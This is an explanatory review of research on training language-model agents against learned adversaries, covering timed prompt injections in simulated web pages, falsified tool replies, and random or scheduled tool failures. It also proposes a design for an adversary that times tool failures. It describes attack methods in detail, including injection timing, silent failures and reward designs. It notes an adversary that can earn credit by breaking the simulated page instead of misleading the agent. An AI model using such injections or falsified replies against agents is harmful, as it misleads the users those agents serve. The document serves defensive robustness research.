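With six attempts, a task the agent solves three times scores 1, and a task it solves five times scores one third. A task it always or never solves scores 0. The agent's learning rule compares attempts at the same task, so the agent learns nothing from a task when all attempts get the same verdict. In one recorded training run, this happened in 178 of 300 groups of attempts during the agent's first update.

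The curriculum learns from these scores and writes a new batch of tasks, and the agent trains on them. After three rounds, the curriculum stops learning but continues to supply tasks, and the adversary joins for another three rounds. In each, the adversary first learns against a fixed agent, and then the agent trains against the updated adversary. By design, half of the agent's tasks contain new injections, a quarter are clean, and a quarter contain injections from earlier rounds so that the agent doesn't forget how to handle them.

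### Credit for turning a success into a failure

The adversary earns its reward only for what Hashmi and colleagues call a success flip. The procedure is as follows:

1. The curriculum proposes tasks, and the agent attempts each one several times without interference. Only tasks with a success rate of at least one half go forward.
2. The agent runs these tasks again, and the system saves the history of each run at every step. Tasks without a single successful run drop out.
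3. The adversary reads the user's goal and the first page. It proposes a notice, the step at which to insert it, and a piece of text that will show whether the notice has appeared. It may also name an action that it wants the agent to take.
4. The system resumes each saved run at the chosen step. The world model adds the notice to the next page, and the agent continues from there.
5. The judge reads the complete new run. The adversary earns credit if the original run succeeded, the notice appeared, and the new run failed.

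For saved run $i$, let $c_i=1$ if the original run succeeded, $b_i=1$ if the resumed run failed, and $v_i=1$ if the notice appeared. Each is 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i\,b_i\,v_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

minus a penalty for proposals that closely resemble others in the same batch.

Suppose that four of six saved runs succeeded and that a notice at step 3 makes three of those four fail. The adversary earns 3/4. If it earned a reward for every failure, the two runs that had failed anyway would normally count too, for a total of 5/6. A notice that the agent ignored completely would still earn 2/6. With the success flip, it earns nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

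Part of this correction would happen anyway. The adversary's learning rule compares several proposals for the same task and subtracts their average reward, so failures that all the proposals share cancel out. Resuming saved runs matters more for timing. If each proposal had its own fresh run, the agent might make a fatal mistake at step 2, and the adversary would be rewarded for a notice planned for step 8. One proposal might also beat another just because the agent happened to do badly in its runs. Starting from the same successful runs prevents the first error and reduces the second. Hashmi and colleagues didn't train an adversary on the plain reward for comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

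*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) does use the plain reward, giving its adversary the negative of the agent's average reward on each task. The adversary writes the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' replies, so it could earn a high reward by writing a task that is too hard for the agent even without malicious content, unless something else screens out such tasks.

Chance can still affect the success flip after the run resumes. The agent and the world model make random choices, so a successful run can fail the second time even if the notice has no effect. The evaluation gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Hashmi and colleagues compared 9,449 pairs of episodes with the same agent, task and seed, one with an adversary and one without. The agent succeeded only without the adversary in 29.1% of the pairs, and only with it in 5.5%. An injection is unlikely to help the agent, so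 the 5.5% is mostly chance, and chance should turn at least as many successes into failures. By that estimate, about a fifth of the apparent damage would have occurred without any injection. The share may be lower in training, where the two runs have the same beginning. Resuming the saved runs once more without a notice would measure that share directly.

### Naming a step in advance or waiting for one

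During training, the adversary chooses the step at which to inject before seeing the run, so its schedule is fixed and has one entry. It can adapt the step to the task but not to what the agent does. In the evaluation, it has to act as a timing policy. Before each new page, it sees the current page and the action the agent has chosen, and it either waits or injects. Its first request to inject uses up the budget, even if the world model doesn't show the notice.

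In the evaluation, the adversary therefore has to decide whether to inject on the current page or wait for a possibly better chance on a later one, which it never practised in training. Because training didn't reward waiting, any skill at it would have to come from the original language model or carry over from planning in advance.

It also learns little from training about which step to name. If a proposal lacks a usable step number, the system uses step 1, and Hashmi and colleagues don't report how often that happens. A step earns no credit if the run ends before reaching it. Because some runs end sooner than others, this favours early steps, whether or not the agent is weak there.

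In the evaluation, the adversaries from the three rounds injected early, at median turns of 2, 3 and 2, while an undisturbed episode averaged 7.4 actions. These medians are weak evidence of good timing. An adversary that ignored the page and requested an injection with a probability of 21% at each of seven turns would make a request in about 81% of episodes, as the first-round adversary did, and its median would be turn 3.

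The three learned adversaries also left many injections unused, making no request in 19%, 34% and 21% of episodes, even though a saved injection has no use once the episode ends. This may be partly because they couldn't tell when an episode was about to end. The agent completed about 75% of the tasks in episodes without a request, compared with 41% to 54% in those with one. Some of that gap may reflect which tasks the adversaries chose, but it suggests that waiting too long made their attacks considerably less effective.

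The experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of content. The adversary proposes the notice and the step together and receives one reward for both. Hashmi and colleagues report no test in which the same notices appear at a fixed step or at random steps. The agent may have learned to resist misleading notices whenever they appear.

### How much each stage contributed

The table shows the percentage of test tasks that the judge accepted. The third column averages the results against the adversaries from the three training rounds. Kimi-K3 is a much stronger language model that took no part in training and had the same limit of one injection.

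| Agent | No adversary | Learned adversaries | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.89 | 48.07 | 23.00 |
| After the curriculum stage | 79.33 | 54.34 | – |
| After adversarial round 1 | 77.33 | 53.70 | 29.67 |
| After adversarial round 2 | 78.00 | 56.44 | 30.33 |
| After adversarial round 3 | 81.33 | 57.48 | 30.72 |
| Adversarial stage only | 76.67 | 57.04 | – |
| Larger model, Qwen3.5-9B | 78.22 | 56.96 | – |

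Training raised completion in all three columns, but 6.27 points of the 9.41-point gain against the learned adversaries came from the curriculum stage, in which the agent never saw an injection. The adversarial stage added the other 3.14 points, and the agent's average had already varied by almost 3 points between repeated evaluations before that stage. Most of the adversarial stage's benefit was against the first-round adversary, with a gain of 5.78 points compared with 1.11 against the last one.

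Against Kimi-K3, nearly all of the improvement was present after the first adversarial round, and Hashmi and colleagues conclude that the gain arrives with that round. But they didn't test the agent from the end of the curriculum stage against Kimi-K3, so the 6.67 points between the first and third rows include three rounds of ordinary practice as well as one round with the adversary. Practice alone could account for much of the gain. According to separate tests in a real browser, the curriculum stage mainly taught the agent to finish the job, and under Kimi-K3 the untrained agent failed to send a final message in 28.3% of episodes, compared with 14.0% to 15.4% for the trained versions.

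The "adversarial stage only" row comes from an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method. This one skipped the curriculum stage, so training went straight from the original model to the three rounds with an adversary. The final agent scored 4.67 points lower than the full method's without an adversary, but only 0.44 points lower against the learned adversaries. After the second round, it scored slightly higher than the full method's agent under attack. The curriculum stage therefore made the agent better at its ordinary tasks but added almost nothing to its final robustness.

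The gains from the two stages overlap heavily. Against the learned adversaries, the curriculum stage alone adds 6.27 points and the adversarial stage alone adds 8.97, but together they add only 9.41, possibly because both give the agent practice at filling in forms. The larger model, which had none of this training, did about as well as the final agent under attack, which also suggests that general ability matters. The ablation doesn't show what the adversary contributes because it doesn't match the amount of computation. Giving the agent three more curriculum rounds in place of the adversarial ones would show this.

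All these percentages come from one trained agent at each stage. The three seeds (two for Kimi-K3) are repeated evaluations of the same checkpoint, not separate training runs. A second training run could produce a different gain, and the reported variation doesn't measure how much the gain differs between training runs.

Kimi-K3 did far more damage than the learned adversaries, but much of its advantage may come from writing requests that the world model carries out, rather than from better timing. It made a request in at least 95% of episodes, and the text it asked for appeared on the page in 72% to 81%. For the learned adversaries, the exact text appeared in fewer than 0.5%, although the check in training is looser and accepts a page that contains most of the words. Hashmi and colleagues don't test an untrained copy of the adversary, so it is unclear how much the adversary itself learned.

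### When the page itself stops working

After an injection, the task may no longer be possible. The world model can drop a button that the agent needs, and nobody checks for this before counting the run as a failure. In 13.4% of the cases where a success became a failure, the agent took the same actions in both episodes and only its final message differed. In one example, the simulated site refused the completed form after an injected warning and the agent reported the refusal to the user, which is closer to a tool failure than to an agent being misled.

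The success flip gives the adversary full credit in such a case, so the adversary can learn to break the simulated page instead of misleading the agent. Schott and colleagues' reward-preserving attacks address a similar problem by keeping part of the return within the agent's reach. In *AdvSim2Real*, the agent can't learn to complete an impossible task, but it can still learn to avoid an action if the adversary named that action as the one it wants the agent to take. A failed attempt then earns 0 for avoiding the action and −1 for taking it. If the adversary named no action, every failed attempt earns −1, and the agent learns nothing from comparing them.

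The judge also wrongly accepted two runs in which the agent submitted totals of 10,102 and 8,862 instead of the correct 21,042. An adversary can therefore earn credit for breaking a run that had never succeeded. The judge reads the altered pages too, so an injection might change the verdict without changing what the agent does.

Hashmi and colleagues checked the curriculum stage in a real browser, where a program compared each submitted form with the correct answer. The success rate rose from 25.56% to 44.44%, which confirms that the agent had become better at the tasks. But almost half of its successes in simulation after this stage had no matching success in the browser, so the simulated scores overstate its performance. Wrong verdicts may not explain all of these cases, since the browser also handles actions and page content differently. The researchers didn't test the adversarial stage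 in the browser, so all the evidence for greater robustness comes from the judge's verdicts on simulated pages.

### Other adversaries trained with language-model agents

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also trains a web agent and an adversary together, in a method called ARLAS. The adversary adds an injection at every step of episodes that last at most five steps. It is rewarded only if the agent leaks the user's private information and penalized if the task merely fails, so it gains nothing by breaking the page. Without an adversary, untrained agents leaked information in only 2% of episodes, so there is little need for saved runs to establish what caused a leak.

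The agent in ARLAS trains against the adversaries from all earlier rounds. On new tasks, training reduced the leak rate against the strongest adversary from 55% to 37% and raised task completion under attack from 15% to 33%. These results concern the content of the injections, not their timing.

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) allows several injections per run, but only at preset places in the tools' replies. The adversary writes a new injection whenever the agent reaches one of these places, and can base it on what the agent did after earlier injections. Training the adversary and the agent together reduced the adversary's success rate from 41.3% to 25.8%. The agent then learned from examples in which stronger models completed the tasks safely, and the rate fell to 0.2%.

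Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of injections per run while keeping the adversary fixed. Against the untrained agent, the adversary succeeded in 28.6% of runs with one injection, 37.2% with two, 39.3% with three, and 42.1% with no cap. A single injection thus achieved about two thirds of the uncapped success rate, even though the adversary used it at the first injection point the agent reached instead of choosing when to inject. The adversary had no valid way to skip that point and save its injection for later, because an empty reply counted as a formatting error.

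## Tool failures at random or preset moments in language-model agents

The web agent's adversary decides when to insert its one notice, whereas researchers who make an agent's tools fail time the failures at random or by a fixed rule. Nobody seems to have published a study in which an adversary learns when a tool should fail, although one could easily exist in such a new field. The studies of random and preset failures show how many failures an agent can learn from and which ones it overlooks.

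### Random failures during training

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained agents on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. The agent uses six tools to look up flights, hotels, restaurants and sights, then writes an itinerary that must fit the user's budget and other wishes. For the experiment on failures, they used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They first trained it to imitate 1,198 successful runs by a stronger model, then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 tasks.

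During training, every tool call had the same chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. The researchers varied that chance from 0% to 10%, kept everything else the same, and tested the trained agents with tools that always worked. In their main experiments, an agent with the same model, reward and learning algorithm solved 48.2% of the test tasks with no injected failures. Failure rates of up to 5% in training made little difference to the test results. At 10%, success dropped clearly, and learning was slower and less steady.

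Wu, Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of reward. An agent that keeps running into failures rarely finishes a task, so it rarely learns what a good run looks like. A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. The learning algorithm, GRPO, compares eight attempts at the same task. Before reinforcement learning, the agent solved 12.2% of the test tasks, and the runs it had imitated averaged 9.2 tool calls. The calculation assumes that every attempt takes nine calls, all tasks are equally hard and a single failure ruins an attempt.

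| Failure rate per call | Attempts with no failure | Attempts that succeed | Groups of eight with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 12.2% | 65% |
| 5% | 63% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 10% | 39% | 4.7% | 32% |

The real effect is probably smaller, because the agent can repeat a failed call and the reward gives partial credit for some incomplete successes. But another experiment in the same paper supports the explanation. Agents that practised only on hard tasks, with no tool failures, also rarely succeeded during practice. They solved 25.9% of the test tasks, compared with 49.9% for agents that practised on a mixture.

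Random failures could also mislead the agent. If two attempts are equally good but only one encounters a failure, the algorithm reinforces whatever the luckier attempt did. Counting the groups in which all eight attempts earned the same reward would help separate missing rewards from misleading ones.

The wording of the error may have made matters worse. The message said that the tool was not available, although the next call to it would usually work. The system prompt also instructs the agent to treat tool outputs as authoritative. An agent that followed this instruction and believed the message would stop using the tool, and no other tool supplies the same information.

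The tests contained no failures, so this experiment measures how much failures in training reduced the agent's performance in ordinary conditions, but not whether the agent became better at coping with failures.

### A failure rate is not a budget

A failure rate of 10% sounds mild, but an agent that makes 40 calls will meet at least one failure in 98.5% of its runs:

$$1-0.9^{40}=0.985.$$

If each tool call fails independently with 10% probability, a run of 40 calls has four failures on average. About 22% of these runs have two or fewer, and about 10% have seven or more. At the same rate, a run of nine calls averages 0.9 failures, and 39% of runs have none. Results from a short task at a 10% failure rate are therefore weak evidence about a long task at that rate. A count budget of two allows at most two failures in a run of either length.

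The agent also influences the number of failures. If calls fail at a fixed rate, an agent that retries meets more failures than one that gives up, because each retry is another call that can fail. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), an untrained agent made 7.1 calls per simulated shop-service task in normal conditions and 13.9 when tools and users were unreliable.

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combines a fixed failure rate with a cap. Each call has a 40% chance of failing until the episode has had five random failures, and a tool can fail at random at most twice in a row. The cap is a count budget, but the high rate uses it up quickly. Ignoring the limit on consecutive failures, a 40-call run would reach the cap by call 20 in about 95% of cases, and the rest of the run would have no random failures. The random-timing baseline needs failures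 that can occur anywhere in the run, so adding a cap to a fixed rate doesn't produce it.

In these tests, the cap on failures affected task completion much less than the failure rate did. An untrained agent completed 23.9% of tasks with a cap of three failures and 21.9% with a cap of seven, even though the higher cap also allowed three failures in a row instead of one. With the cap at five, lowering the rate from 40% to 5% raised completion from 21.6% to 53.2%. At 5%, most episodes probably never reach the cap, so the rate determines how many failures occur. At 40%, three early failures are apparently enough to stop an agent that hasn't learned to recover, so further failures make little difference.

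### Keeping enough successes to learn from

One way to avoid a shortage of reward is to disturb only some attempts. Chen, Cai and colleagues do this in NoisyAgent, which makes 64 attempts at each task. Training starts without noise and later adds it to up to half of the attempts. In those attempts, a tool returns an error or a truncated, misleading or padded reply, or the simulated user is vague or inconsistent. NoisyAgent selects the affected tool calls at random.

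A schedule sets the amount of noise by comparing the agent's success rates in clean and noisy attempts. If the gap is below 5 percentage points, it adds noise to more attempts and disturbs tool calls more often. The agent's performance therefore affects how much noise there is but not when it occurs.

The algorithm also scores clean and noisy attempts in separate groups. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 60% of clean attempts and 20% of noisy ones succeed. A success then scores 0.82 in a clean attempt and 2.0 in a noisy one, while a failure scores −1.22 and −0.5 respectively. If equal numbers of both were scored in a single group, every success would score 1.22 and every failure −0.82. Separate scoring therefore gives the agent more credit for succeeding despite the noise and penalizes it less for failing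 under noise.

The table shows success rates on food-delivery tasks for a model with 8 billion parameters, in percent.

| Training | Tested with noise | Tested without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Mixed attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Mixed attempts, scheduled difficulty | 21.50 | 22.25 |

Training with noise in every attempt was worse than training with no noise, even when the test was noisy. That fits the explanation Wu, Sun and colleagues gave for their result. But the schedule relies on the gap between clean and noisy attempts, which can't be measured without clean ones, so this version may also have trained with a different amount of noise. The schedule itself added only 1.5 points in the noisy test, much less than mixing clean and noisy attempts did.

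Averaged over six groups of tasks, NoisyAgent scored 3.8 points higher in noisy tests than the same algorithm trained without noise, and 4.7 points higher with a model of 32 billion parameters. In clean tests, the gains were 1.3 and 1.8 points. Chen, Cai and colleagues don't separate the effects of unreliable tools and unreliable users, so the share of the gain due to tool failures is unknown. The noisy tests come from *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which several of the same researchers built around the same two sources of noise. *AgentNoiseBench* suggests adversarial training as future work.

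The 5-point threshold can miss an agent's vulnerability to well-timed failures. In the invented 40-call example, two randomly timed failures caused a drop of only 4.4 points, so the schedule would treat the agent as adapted and add more random failures, even though the agent still had no defence against two well-placed ones.

Agents can also learn to recover from failures by imitation. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to imitate about 50,000 recorded runs, 80% of which contained failures. They cut each failed run off at the first error and had GPT-5 write the rest, for example by retrying the call, correcting its input, switching tools or stopping with an explanation. A simulator injected further errors at specified turns. The agent can learn from these finished recoveries without first discovering one itself, which may be why such a high share of failures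 did no obvious harm here.

When a tool fails during a test, the PALADIN agent also looks up the most similar case in a list of more than 55 failures and follows the advice for that case. The table shows the percentage of failures from which each of four models recovered. The comparison agent trained only on successful runs.

| Model | Trained on successes | PALADIN without the list | PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|
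| Gemma 12B | 32.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 33.5 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking | 51.4 | 81.2 | 96.1 |
| Llama 8B | 49.2 | 48.6 | 79.8 |

Training on recoveries helped three of the models even without the list, but Llama's whole gain over the comparison agent depended on the list. Gemma improved by 57 percentage points, which the paper describes as "+57% relative". GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools in the tests and graded the results, so agents may have scored well partly for recovering the way GPT-5 would.

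### When retrying cannot work

Random failures usually go away by themselves, which makes retrying look like a good answer to everything. The rule in Bench2Robust that a tool can fail at random only twice in a row even guarantees that a third consecutive call goes through. To make agents learn more than persistence, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues assign each training episode to one of three scenarios:

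- The original tools remain usable, so retrying can work.
- One tool is blocked for the whole episode, and the agent has to switch to another that can do the same job.
- Every route to a solution is blocked, so the agent should stop and report the problem.

Blocked calls don't count towards the cap of five. A blocked tool fails on every call, so the agent learns of the problem as soon as it tries the tool. No scenario covers a tool that works for a while and then breaks for good, where the timing of the failure would matter.

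Their agents, like the one Wu, Sun and colleagues trained, had trouble earning rewards. Before training, an agent seldom recovered from errors on its own, so the researchers added written advice to its prompt during training. The advice lists which tools can replace one another, gives rules for retrying and stopping, and includes estimates of how often the agent recovers from each error with each tool. The reward also includes partial credit for required actions completed in unfinished tasks. Without that credit, in 38% of the training tasks, every attempt earned the same reward.

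The next table shows the percentage of 402 new retail tasks that a 4-billion-parameter model completed. In the last column, the agent had extra tools that it could use in place of the original ones.

| Agent | No failures | Failures, original tools | Failures, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Untrained, with advice | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| Trained | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
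| Trained, with advice | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |

With the original tools, the advice alone added 16.8 points and training alone added 6.3. Part of the advice's advantage comes from feedback during the test, because the system updated its estimates after each task based on whether the agent had succeeded. The training result comes from a single run, so another run might give a noticeably different gain.

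The scenario in which no route can succeed is the least developed. The agent earns no reward for stopping correctly, and the tests of task completion exclude these episodes. An adversary that blocked every route would therefore teach the agent almost nothing about when to stop.

### One failure at a preset point

A preset failure gives the experimenter control over the number of failures and, in principle, over their position. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six finished models on 24 tasks that involve simulated file systems, share trading, travel booking and similar services. Each of the 1,920 trials had either no fault or one of four:

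- The call times out.
- The tool is missing.
- The tool rejects the call because the name of an input has changed.
- The call works, but the agent receives a plausible wrong value.

The fault occurs once, at the first eligible call from the midpoint of the task onward. Kraishan calculates this midpoint from the number of user messages but applies it to the count of tool calls. A task with the median of five messages becomes eligible at call 2, although the reference solutions had a median of seven calls. As a result, 42.1% of the faults came at call 1 or 2.

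The missing-tool and changed-input faults each affect one particular tool, and they occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials because the agent didn't always call that tool after the midpoint. Kraishan had picked the tools from the reference solutions to make a call likely. Timeouts and wrong values could affect any tool and occurred in 99% and 97% of trials. A schedule that names a tool in advance can therefore leave more than a quarter of its failures unused. Kraishan drops the trials in which the fault never occurred, which leaves a non-random sample of trials in which the agent chose to use the affected tool.

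The faults also came at different points in the run. Timeouts and wrong values came at a median of call 2, while missing tools and changed inputs came at a median of call 5. This makes it harder to say why only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Kraishan counts a run as recovered when it leaves the simulated services in the same final state as a fault-free run of the same model. Two fault-free runs matched 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout, a changed input or a wrong value matched a fault-free run about 60% of the time, and runs with a missing tool did so 39.9% of the time.

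Late timing alone can't explain that drop, because changed inputs came equally late and did little harm. Kraishan explains the drop by saying that no retry can bring back a missing tool. But according to the description of the method, each fault occurs once and later calls behave normally. If that is also true of missing tools, a retry would have worked, and the agents may have given up because they treated the message as accurate.

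Other tests also fix the position of the failure. Vuddanti and colleagues inject one error per test episode at a specified turn. According to Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, *RobustBench-TC* (2026) makes the first call fail. In the 40-call example, that call would probably read a file, so its failure would do almost no harm. An experimenter could find out which moments matter only by moving the same fault to different calls in the same task, and the results above don't include that comparison.

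### Visible and silent failures

Kraishan also measured whether the agents noticed that something was wrong. A language model judged this from each affected call, its result and the agent's next message, without being told whether there had been a fault. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error but only 58.8% of those with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked correctly, so some of the apparent detections of wrong values may be false alarms. The cleanest comparison is between timeouts and wrong values, because both came at the same median call, and the gap is just as large (91.6% against 58.8%).

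Kraishan prompted two models to check every result, but their detection of faults hardly changed. Models that reason at length before answering noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often. Both kinds of model recovered about equally often.

In Bench2Robust, the untrained agent completed more tasks when tool failures were silent than when they were explicit. It completed 33.8% of tasks with factual errors in tool replies, 28.9% with outdated values and 20.6% with partial data, compared with between 6.2% and 15.2% with explicit errors. One episode can contain several kinds of failure, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each, but the difference is consistent. In *ToolMaze*, a test that Kraishan cites, recovery instead fell most when failures were silent.

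Part of the disagreement may come from what a silent failure does in each test. In Bench2Robust, an explicit error stops the call from taking effect, while a silent failure lets the call go through and changes only the reply. Kraishan's wrong values also change only the reply. If the agent books a flight and receives the wrong price, the booking still exists. The agent may then tell the user the wrong price, but a score based on the final state of the booking system won't reflect that mistake.

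The silent failures in Bench2Robust and Kraishan's tests therefore don't include the most damaging one in the 40-call example, a write that reports success but saves nothing. The agent would discover the loss only by reading the file again. An adversary limited to the silent failures in these two studies could not cause that failure, whenever it acted.

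## How an adversary that times tool failures would be built and tested

*Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an adversary that learns when an agent's tools should fail. It trained a language model to watch an agent's tool calls, decide at each turn whether to act or wait, and falsify at most three tool replies per run. The attacked agents were not updated during the experiment, so they never learned to cope with the false replies.

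The design below is therefore an inference that combines parts researchers have tested separately. Its calculations use numbers from studies where available and assumed numbers otherwise.

### The game

Take the agent with 40 tool calls again. Each time it makes a call, the adversary moves before the agent gets a reply. The adversary's state contains:

- the transcript so far, including the new call
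- the number of calls made and the maximum allowed
- the remaining budget
- any tool that is already out of order.

The number of calls matters because an unused failure loses its value as the run nears its end.

The adversary can let the call pass or make it fail. A failure has two separate parts, what happens to the tool's data and what the agent sees, so at least four kinds are possible:

| Failure | Does the call take effect? | What the agent sees |
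|---|---|---|
| Refused call | No | An error |
| Lost reply | Yes | A timeout |
| Silent loss | No | A report of success |
| Wrong value | Yes | A plausible but false result |

Once the adversary has used up its budget, the program should allow it only one move, letting the tool call go through, so that the learning algorithm doesn't record failures that never happened.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a simpler version of the software this adversary would need. Interceptors sit between an agent and its tools, so the agent's code needs no changes. The paper specifies each fault by its target, its type and a condition that triggers it, such as the call number. A timing policy would replace that fixed condition and decide when to trigger each fault.

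The adversary's reward is the success that its failures take away. Suppose it first strikes at call 30. The experimenter restores the situation just before that call, then resumes the run $K$ times with the adversary active and $K$ times without any failures. With $y=1$ for a success and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}y_i^{\text{clean}}-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}y_i^{\text{failed}}.$$

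The resumed clean runs keep the adversary from earning credit, on average, for failures due to chance. The success flip of Hashmi and colleagues does not include such runs.

Subtracting the clean runs doesn't change which timing is best. The run is ordinary until the first strike, so on average the clean continuations succeed at the agent's ordinary rate no matter when the adversary strikes. An adversary that waits too long and never strikes earns no reward.

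To restore a run, the experimenter needs the transcript and also the files and databases as they stood before call 30. Resetting the files and databases is easy in a sandbox and usually impossible with a live booking service. Real breakdowns are also a problem, because a crashed server looks much like a failure the adversary caused. Hashmi and colleagues update their adversary only on runs without such breakdowns, and the same rule would make sense here.

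### A budget of two

The budget should reflect how often tools fail. Assume that each of 40 calls fails independently with a probability of 2%. The probability of at most two failures is then

$$0.98^{40}+40(0.02)(0.98)^{39}+780(0.02)^2(0.98)^{38}=0.954.$$

A budget of two therefore covers 95.4% of runs. The general bound that Mannor and colleagues prove is 4.2 at 95% confidence, which gives a budget of four. The 780 in the last term is the number of ways to place two failures in 40 calls.

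Measured failure rates can be much higher than 2%. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) logged 177,700 tool returns from agents on nine public benchmarks, and 24,510 of them, or 13.8%, were errors. At that rate, a run of 40 calls would average 5.5 failures, and a budget of nine would cover 95% of runs. But agents cause some errors themselves, for instance by asking for a file that doesn't exist. An adversary should simulate only the failures that the agent didn't cause, so an experimenter would have to separate the two kinds in the logs before setting a budget.

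Even a budget of two failures is harsh when the adversary chooses their timing. In the 40-call example, the worst pair is the write and one of the three test runs. If each call failed independently 2% of the time, the write and at least one test run would both fail in about one in 850 agent runs. An adversary that finds this pair would cause it in every run. Training therefore needs many runs without failures, or the agent will prepare for a rare event as if it were routine.

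### What a handful of resumed runs can show

The adversary has to learn the value of each moment from a limited number of runs. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the success rate measured over $n$ runs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a success rate of 60%, the standard error of the measured rate is 17 percentage points for eight runs and 5 points for 100. The reward is the difference between two measured rates, so its standard error is larger, about 24 points with eight runs of each kind.

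The next table applies this to the 40-call example. It gives the number of resumed runs of each kind needed for the drop in success to be twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously.

| Call that fails | Success rate falls from 90% to | Runs of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Write | 50% | 9 |
| Test run | 80% | 100 |
| Read | 89.5% | about 29,000 |

An adversary can discover cheaply that the write matters. Ranking the reads against each other would be hopeless.

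Trying every pair is also impractical. With 100 runs for each of the 780 pairs, a single task would take 78,000 runs. Figures from Hashmi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the compute needed. One recorded iteration of their curriculum stage, with a 4-billion-parameter agent, used two GPUs for nearly 21 hours. Its settings imply about 3,600 runs of at most eight actions, or 42 GPU-seconds per run, including learning updates. At that rate, 78,000 runs would take about 900 GPU-hours, and runs of 40 calls would presumably take longer.

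The result might also be wrong. If all 780 pairs did the same harm and left the agent with a 60% success rate, the worst pair would still appear about 15 points worse than average by chance. An experimenter who picks the worst pair in one set of runs therefore needs to measure its effect in a fresh set.

A timing policy can work with less evidence because it doesn't have to evaluate each pair separately. If writes occur in thousands of tasks, it can combine a little evidence from each. This works only for weak moments that recur in a recognisable form. Such a policy could plausibly learn that writes matter more than reads, but not that the twelfth read in one particular task matters slightly more than the seventeenth.

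### When the adversary wins too often

A strong adversary can also leave the agent with nothing to learn from, because GRPO makes no update when every attempt in a group has the same outcome. With groups of eight and a success rate of $p$, the share of such groups is

$$p^8+(1-p)^8.$$

| Success rate under attack | Groups with identical outcomes | Runs needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 8 |
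| 30% | 6% | 8 |
| 10% | 43% | 14 |
| 5% | 66% | 24 |

The adversary that cuts success to 5% wastes two thirds of the agent's groups, even though it looks like the best one. This figure assumes that all tasks are equally hard and that only full success earns credit. Partial credit would reduce the waste, and a mix of very easy and very hard tasks would increase it.

An algorithm can discard groups with identical rewards, but that doesn't replace the missing information. Wu, Sun and colleagues compared plain GRPO with DAPO, a variant that discards such groups, on travel planning without injected failures. Switching from GRPO to DAPO raised the success rate of their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, from 30.1% to 36.9%. It slightly lowered the success rate of the models with 3 billion parameters (from 48.2% to 45.6%) and 7 billion (from 62.8% to 58.4%).

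If almost any two failures break the agent, the adversary also loses its own learning signal, because all schedules earn nearly the same reward however well they are timed.

One remedy is to cap the adversary's reward. If the agent succeeds in 90% of clean runs, the adversary could be rewarded only for the first 50 percentage points of lost success. It would then gain nothing by pushing the success rate below 40%. At that rate, fewer than 2% of groups have identical outcomes. This cap is a cruder version of the lower limit that Schott and colleagues set on the agent's return at every step. Because the capped adversary is no longer trained to find the worst case, the final tests need another adversary without the cap.

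Limiting the credit also weakens the adversary's incentive to make tasks impossible, but doesn't prevent it from doing so. If the write tool never works and nothing can replace it, the agent fails whatever it does. The rules should either forbid such tool failures or reward the agent for stopping and reporting the problem.

### An agent that tries again

Suppose every failure is a refused call, and the next attempt works unless the adversary uses another failure on it. If the adversary has a budget of one failure, the agent needs only one retry. If the budget is $D$, an agent that makes up to $D+1$ attempts at each call always gets through, whatever the timing, as long as it has enough calls left. An agent trained against a budget of two might therefore look very robust when it has only learned to try each call up to three times.

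Retrying does not fix the other kinds of failure. If a booking goes through but the reply is lost, a second attempt may book the same flight again. After a silent loss, the agent has no reason to retry unless it reads the file back. An adversary that can choose among all four kinds would probably learn to avoid refused calls, and the experimenter might need a separate budget for each kind.

Many real failures also outlast a retry. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, studied tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between language models and outside software. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from the public code repositories of such tools and had a language model classify the failures that people described. They sorted them by how long they last:

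- A permanent failure affects every call until somebody repairs the cause.
- An intermittent failure comes and goes in bursts.
- A transient failure soon disappears without a repair.

Permanent failures made up 91.3% of the cases Iannillo and colleagues kept, intermittent ones 8.0% and transient ones 0.75%. These figures reflect what people report rather than how often tools fail, and few users file a bug report when a call works on the second attempt. Iannillo and colleagues treat the mix as a stress test.

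They then drew failures at random from this mix while agents worked on 25 tasks. The average score for completing the task, graded by a language model, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Retrying and the other defences built into three common agent frameworks left most of the problem unsolved. Because all the failures came from the same mix, the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in score was due to the failures' persistence.

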